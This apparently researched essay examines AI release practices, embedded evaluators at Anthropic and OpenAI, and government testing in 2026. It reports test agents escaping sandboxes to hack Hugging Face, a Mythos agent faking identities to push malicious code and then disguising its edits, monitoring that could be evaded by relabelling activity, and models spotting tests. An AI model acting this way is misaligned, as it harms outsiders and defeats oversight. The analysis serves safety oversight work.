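The simplest argument for starting small is that fewer people can misuse a model whose dangers nobody fully knows. If one user in 10,000 would commit a serious crime with it, a release to ten million people would reach about 1,000 such users. A release to 5,000 people would have about a 39% chance of reaching even one, and identity checks should lower that chance further.

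A restricted release also gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers have a similar tool. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Google had fixed at least one of them by the time OpenAI announced the model in August. OpenAI had also found more than 400 serious vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system and was still working with others to fix them.

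*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving access first to the makers of major operating systems and security products, because a weakness in their software affects many others and because they can protect the model from theft. Smaller defenders would get partial access, and more of them could join as the known vulnerabilities are repaired. Repairs are a sensible basis for widening access because they can be counted.

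The head start can end early if outsiders get access to the model. AI Directory, a weak source, relays a report by The Verge that some unauthorised people got access to Mythos. If each of 50 partners had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 40%. With ten partners it would be about 10%. Adding partners therefore increases the risk of a breach, though it also helps find more faults. The head start also ends if another developer releases a comparable model without restrictions, as the Brown students did with their replica of GPT-2.

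### What chosen users miss

A restricted stage is badly suited to finding some faults, such as the weakness in Fable 5's filters. Glasswing partners had used Mythos models since April, but they had little reason to look for ways around filters because they had been given access so that filters would not block their work. The researchers at Amazon got past Fable's filters within days of its public release.

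Early users are often customers, and customers mostly complain about what stops them working. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too much, and its successor completed 95% of advanced requests, up from 57.3%. That feedback was useful for a tool meant for professionals. But the group didn't include the people who might be harmed by a stolen copy of the model or a careless user, so nobody was there to complain that it complied with too many requests.

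These programmes also limit what members can test. Members may use a dangerous model for security work, but they don't get general permission to test the model itself. An approved user may use Claude to attack software, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, including its ban on bypassing guardrails without permission. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so members can't examine what Mythos would do with the biology filters off. OpenAI likewise restricts Daybreak users to systems they own or have permission to test.

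*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raised the further worry that early testers might lose their access if they shared unflattering results. Neither company's rules list criticism as a ground for removal, but a small firm that depends on Mythos for its income might hesitate to embarrass Anthropic, especially if it hopes to move up a tier.

A Hausa-speaking nurse has no obvious place in staged access. She could apply for Defense Access, but she doesn't do security work. Fifty security companies could use a model for a year without asking the medical questions she might ask, such as questions about paracetamol.

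### Turning a restriction into a test

A stage works as a test only if a bad result can stop the next stage, so the company should publish its conditions for proceeding before it has the results. OpenAI said it was confident in releasing the largest GPT-2 model because of minimal evidence of misuse, the benefits people had found and its partners' research. Those were reasonable grounds, but outsiders could not tell what finding would have stopped the release. Solaiman and colleagues themselves called for better ways to weigh such decisions.

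The conditions for wider release also have to suit the size of the group. If users make *n* independent requests and none goes wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 requests without a failure, and showing one below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of request those users made, so a test on software questions wouldn't establish the failure rate on medical ones.

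A company might object that published conditions would help attackers or go out of date when somebody invents a new attack. It could still publish the required result and keep the test questions secret. For its current pause, Anthropic could state how many hours of expert attack the new filters must withstand and what share of harmless requests they may block. If it later changed those numbers, it could explain why.

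Independent researchers would also need places in the early stages, with written permission to test the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so testers would not depend on the company's goodwill. A lottery among qualified applicants would be cheaper and would stop a company from choosing only researchers friendly to it. For deeper research, Shevlane suggested that an outsider could send the company a program for analysing the model. The company could run it and return the results without giving away the weights.

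Such places in the test group need not add much risk. A nurse who tests the model with its filters on poses much less risk than a penetration tester whose version will write attack code.

Finally, the company would have to report what it learned at each stage. OpenAI did this better with GPT-2 than with some of its recent models. It published a report in August 2019 and an updated one in November, which included unwelcome findings about bias and the limits of its monitoring. When it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber seven years later, it disclosed a test on which the new model did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also published praise from a customer with early access and left the system card for "a later date".

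A useful report on the small-group test would give the number of users and requests, the languages and professions in the group, the failures users found, and what the company changed as a result. If the report showed that the first 50 organisations had asked nothing in Hausa and nothing about children's medicines, the company would know to admit users who could test those areas next.

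## Evaluators working inside the companies

Even when a company releases a model in stages, outsiders get access only after it has finished training the model. They can't see how the model behaved during development, or how the company's staff use more advanced models that customers don't have. In 2026 some outside assessors began working inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems, staff or records, to examine dangers that aren't visible in a finished model.

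### What a finished model can't show

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a model's final checkpoint (the version saved at the end of training), and they received it shortly before release. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, for three reasons.

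Some of the worst harm could happen while a company is still using a model internally. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. Apollo Research points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed three incidents in which its internal models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

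Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. In March 2026, a METR employee attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found flaws that no test of the model alone would have revealed. One was that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent's activity could be hidden by changing a single setting that relabelled it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's systems. Another flaw left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it.

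The third reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. During one part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model said it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. They also warn that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, can increase during training and then stop being visible.

Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 8% of test tasks halfway through training, but in only 0.1% at the end. An outsider who runs 200 tasks on the final checkpoint has an 18% chance of seeing even one attempt. The same tasks on the halfway checkpoint would produce about 16. The later training may have removed the behaviour, or it may have taught the model to behave well when a task looks like a test. To find out which, an evaluator would need the intermediate checkpoints and a record of what the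 company had rewarded.

Evaluators could do some of this from their own offices, since a company can share old checkpoints over the internet as easily as new ones. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concede this but think evaluators do better on site. A company can show sensitive material on its own laptops without sending access keys over the internet. Evaluators can also check that they are testing the real system instead of an outdated copy, and ask the engineers about anything odd.

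The Hugging Face investigation shows both the benefit and the limits of being on site. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits so they could clear up questions about the data. However, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

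### The September promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He offered an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's risk staff. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Public alarm about the Hugging Face hack probably helped, since Altman made his promise after details of the hack had emerged.

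Evaluators soon spelled out what they thought such promises should mean. On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
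2. Companies should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
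4. Evaluators should have protection against retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and the loss of their funding.
5. Access should match that of senior employees who do similar risk work, and include candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The signatories included the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as the chief executive of the evaluation lab Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. Transluce and METR stood to gain from better access, but several of the demands also restrict evaluators. For example, a firm that sells other services to AI companies would not qualify.

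METR was already working inside Anthropic, where its eleven-week study had begun a month before the pledges. After the talks over publication that Reuters described, Anthropic announced in mid-October that METR would publish its own assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements.

### Four assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the computations inside AI models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of most of the tasks, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's own work.

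| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) that its own tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
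| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again, after its stress test earlier in the autumn.

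Apollo Research will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim is important because if a model could plan to subvert its controls without leaving readable traces, finding no attempts in tests or internal use would be much less reassuring.

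These are sensible priorities after the Hugging Face hack, but they leave out most of the faults that ordinary users meet. The nurse could never learn from her own account how many Hausa-speaking parents had received a wrong dose. An evaluator with access to a company's logs could in principle count them, but none of the four has that task. In its letter, the Forum also exempts customers' sensitive data from the access it demands, and describes embedding as an addition to wider access for independent researchers, not a replacement.

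### What the evaluators may publish

The terms differ from one agreement to the next, and a small difference in wording can decide whether readers see the evidence.

| Agreement | Time and staff | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them significantly |
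| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only internally | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

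Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on testing, internal use and detection. Transluce will publish one report and has editorial control over it, subject to the restrictions in the table. Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo Research's terms protect its ability to publish conclusions better than its ability to publish the evidence for them. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's monitoring failed for a week, and the proof is a log that also reveals how the monitoring works. OpenAI couldn't object to the finding just because it is embarrassing, but it could truthfully call the log confidential. Readers would then learn of the failure but have to trust Apollo Research's account without seeing the log.

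The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can tell the public only about released ones. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. If Transluce found a dangerous fault in an unreleased model, the committee could act on it, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

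Even so, the terms are better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. Under the contract terms excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed written approval before they published anything. The outputs of unreleased models were confidential, and so were the terms of the contract itself, so assessors could not freely tell readers what they had agreed to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions and limits as an essential part of the new agreement.

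### Talking to employees

Altman's phrase "employee-like access" has become the main point of dispute. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing."

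Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo Research's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it another way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety test had been skipped, Apollo Research could look for the test in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

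Requiring confirmation is defensible, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Requiring OpenAI's involvement in conversations is harder to defend, because an employee with doubts about a manager is unlikely to voice them in front of the company. Charnock and colleagues note that people may tell an evaluator things they have never raised with management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see.

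OpenAI dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. The three have replied to the accusation, and their dismissal does not prove they did anything wrong. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest that agreements should expressly preserve any legal right to blow the whistle.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance, said the evaluators could work with highly sensitive models and tools that OpenAI's own researchers rely on. OpenAI also has practical reasons to be cautious about sharing Slack with evaluators, since messages about safety may sit beside personal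 information and business plans. It could reduce much of that risk by opening only the channels that its safety and monitoring teams use.

The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't yet delivered what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and it has little reason to understate what it negotiated. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the pilot because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and nobody had forced it to act. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be better evidence of whether the pilot was a first step, but they haven't settled the details.

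### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November was the first large test of the idea. It estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was twice as fast as its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this scale had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

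Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the higher figure could be fair.

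METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress rose from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would have been 1.2 units a year. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasised that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors on their own, less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong. The figure might be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which is too wide a range to support so precise a date. Even the lower figure would make an independent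 check on Anthropic's progress useful.

The study also showed what evaluators can learn from private documents. According to Brinsa, METR used figures found only in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. The public version had put the factor below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

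METR disclosed at the top of its report that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence to keep it from other developers. METR could do this because it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended significantly on them. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. This was an improvement on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which had left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

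Readers who know that something is missing still can't tell whether it was good or bad. In Grossman's model, a buyer assumes the worst when the seller of a closed box of apples says nothing about its contents. METR's readers can't safely make that assumption, because Anthropic would want to keep a valuable training secret from rivals whether it made the company look careful or reckless.

Anthropic's right to redact was also wider than Amodei had proposed in September. The METR agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Amodei's proposal limited redaction to material that was commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, and ruled out removing findings just because they were unfavourable. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, so there is no sign that Anthropic used the wider right to hide an unfavourable conclusion.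 The narrower wording would still give readers more reason to trust the next report.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

OpenAI chose the four organisations, and it must approve each Transluce employee who will work on site. It may screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. This has a precedent in nuclear safeguards, where governments must consent to the individual inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends. A company could also use this power to keep out a critic, so evaluators should at least be free to report any rejections.

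Transluce and its staff will take no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, devices and workspace. METR also took no money from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. In 2025 OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Paying regardless of results prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

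If evaluators refuse payment from the companies they test, somebody else has to fund their work. Apollo Research's pilot at one company took six people four months, or two person-years. At a hypothetical $250,000 per person per year for salary and overheads, that is $500,000. If donors paid for all such work, organisations without rich donors could not take part. Companies could instead contribute to a common fund that pays evaluators regardless of their findings, which would go some way towards the secure funding the Forum's letter asked for.

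Goodfire raises the clearest question about commercial ties. Mowshowitz thought its task looked much like contract work for OpenAI, since it will help the company's researchers debug their training. He also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm whose client might make another offer is less detached than an auditor should be. Goodfire's work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but "technical help" would describe it better than "independent assessment".

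Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on methods to stop models from scheming. That experience should help its staff ask good questions, but they may now have to judge the results of training methods they helped to test.

Many people in AI safety, including some who work at evaluation organisations, also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. A critic could worry that such evaluators will exaggerate danger, while evaluators who have worked at AI companies might play it down. Charnock and colleagues think it would be impractical to ban everyone with past connections, because so few people have the expertise. They prefer disclosure, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a company they have assessed or one of its rivals. Readers could also compare the findings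 of evaluators with different backgrounds, which is a good reason for companies to admit several, as the Forum demands.

METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can criticise its host and still be invited back. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. Three months later, METR began its study inside Anthropic, and in November it judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

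The field now depends heavily on METR, which has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI several times in 2026. That helps METR compare the companies, but if its staff overlook a kind of danger, they may overlook it at both.

### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. Two of the researchers also signed the Forum's letter and so are not neutral about whether embedding should go ahead, but the group sets out the drawbacks of each option as well as the benefits. Transluce's pilot shows how far one actual agreement is from their recommendations.

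| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and alignment (whether models pursue their developers' goals) | Alignment tests |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with access equal to that of comparable employees | From selected models, tests, transcripts and documents |
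| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When do they work? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | From early December, with a follow-up intended for early 2027 |
| What terms apply? | Agreed access, security rules, independence and legal protection | Editorial control and no payment, but OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| What does the public learn? | Detailed reports at least every three months | One report, on released models only |
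| Who hears serious concerns? | A senior safety employee, then the board, and in extreme cases a government body | OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

Their most demanding recommendation is continuous access. A six-week visit covers less than an eighth of the year, and the company may change its models, tools and monitoring many times during the rest. A permanent team could investigate changes as they happen and check that fixes last, but it would cost more and might become too friendly with the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work off site review the team's findings. The US government bases at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant and rotates them to help keep them independent.

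Where continuous access isn't yet possible, companies could accept regular visits and extra ones after serious incidents. Visits by invitation are easier to arrange, but a company might invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Unannounced visits would give a better picture of ordinary practice, as they do in food inspection, but they are difficult at an AI company because an evaluator may need vetting and a secure laptop before seeing anything. An evaluator who has already been vetted and equipped could make surprise checks much more easily.

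Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company withdraw before the findings come out. It might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it could badly distort the public record. Suppose ten companies host assessments, three get bad results, and two of those three withdraw. The public would see eight reports, only one of them bad. If the agreement required each company to disclose that it had hosted an assessment, readers would at least know that two reports were missing. In their recommendations, Charnock and colleagues prefer that companies have no power to block findings.

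Embedded evaluators also need to report to someone with the power to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may "not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about developing new models. METR's report on its March pilot describes no formal route for escalating a concern if Anthropic had refused to fix its monitoring. Anthropic did fix the most urgent bug within a day, but an evaluator needs such a route most when the fix is expensive, such as pausing a training run.

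Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach, and a court could also demand an embedded evaluator's findings. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the company of such a demand and seek confidential treatment, but a judge can still order disclosure. While embedding remains voluntary, a company that admits evaluators takes on a risk that its rivals can avoid by refusing them. At American nuclear plants, the law gives inspectors a right to be there whether or not the owner agrees.

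## Government testing and legal duties

The United States and Britain each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models, and both institutes depend on companies agreeing to take part. Neither has the right of entry that American nuclear inspectors have.

### How the British and American institutes get access

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its core work is largely unchanged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

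On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply copies with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The tests focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

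CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), but few of the results are public. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the government also did not disclose the terms of the agreements or any controls it might impose on a model that did badly. CAISI has published detailed reports on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which it could test without permission because anyone can download their weights.

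UK AISI also tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and whether they misbehave when they have the opportunity. For the misbehaviour tests, it ran simulated scenarios on three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI publishes more about its methods than CAISI does.

A company can legally refuse pre-release testing by either institute. The institute can still test the released product through an ordinary account, but it loses access to the model before release and to the version without filters. The company loses free testing by people who may know about threats that its own staff aren't cleared to learn about. It also loses the chance to reassure readers by describing that testing in its system card.

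### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 UK AISI lost control of a test of models without their filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, in which an AI agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do, and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

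Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 out-of-bounds actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how either model would behave elsewhere, partly because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

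In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment.

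AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect and that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. It accepted part of the responsibility. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the fourth day, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The faulty prompts don't explain every case, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they could have solved the task as intended.

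AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, with a longer technical report. It had already warned GitHub, which hosts the project, and it planned a review by METR. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely. On 31 August the company described the test conditions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and reported that it was analysing what had happened.

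AISI and Anthropic both followed up on the incident in October. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* replayed the scenario and found that Mythos attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic's assessment called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". These are unflattering findings for a company to publish about its product, and they count in favour of the arrangement.

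### Who bears the risk of a test

The maintainer the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had disclosed similar accidents in tests built by an outside evaluation partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setting had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, using Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and confirmed four such incidents in all. In each case the models were running without their cyber safeguards, as is standard for these tests.

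This kind of testing also brings bad publicity that the company can't control. AISI chose the settings, but the Axios headline was about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacking. AISI got bad publicity too, when the programmer Simon Willison introduced the story with "It happened again" and described the institute as having accidentally attacked other companies (Willison (2026)). The Record noted that the run of incidents had raised questions about who is liable. A cautious executive could conclude that lending out an unfiltered model is a favour that brings the company very little benefit.

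Stopping the tests would be a mistake, because they revealed that a model would deceive strangers to finish a task, and some trusted customers already use Mythos with fewer safeguards than the public gets. AISI is sensibly restricting internet access, adding live monitoring that can block an action, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. A sealed network is a less realistic test of an attacker's abilities, so AISI will sometimes have to accept a less accurate result. Companies and testers could also agree beforehand who compensates an outsider harmed by a test.

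### Thirty days before anyone else

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI and cybersecurity. Most of it concerns protecting government and private computer systems (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also created a voluntary framework under which developers let the government examine their most capable models before release. As part of this, the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

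The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14 (BGR Group, 2026). Because the period ends when the first partners receive the model, the public may wait much longer than 30 days. The executive order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

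That clause addressed the fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after calls from technology leaders, and Lawfare thought this fear was the most revealing concern at the time.

### What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after the order, and following the jailbreak of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Governments mostly use these controls for goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. The ban on access by foreign nationals took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic staff who weren't US citizens, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked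 Export Controls* (2026) explains. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards.

While those controls were still in force, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this bad news and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. The company accepted the arrangement for the time being but did not want it to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Reports that the administration had approved a broad launch appeared on 8 July.

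The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI's consent was formally voluntary, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. The Center for American Progress is on the political left. The Foundation for American Innovation has very different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

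The evidence is two cases within a month, and in Anthropic's case the government acted after release. No company is known to have refused the 30-day review and suffered for it. Still, "licensing in practice" seems a fair description of GPT-5.6's release, since OpenAI wanted to launch, waited at the government's request, and launched when the government agreed.

An ordinary licence at least comes with published standards and a right of appeal. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House finished its framework in early August and decided to show it only to selected companies. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces aren't independent. Some secrecy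 is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from a classified benchmark which abilities the government fears most, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for a refusal.

Secret rules also make it hard to tell whether the government acted for safety reasons or out of a grudge. The administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over military use of Claude, and Transformer suspected that the quarrel mattered more than the jailbreak. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. Companies also can't test their models in advance against a standard they don't know, so one of the main benefits of having a standard is lost.

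### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
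2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

Only the third layer involves outsiders, and it is worded so loosely that a company could satisfy it with an auditor who reads test records and never attacks a model. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers commits the company to publishing the report.

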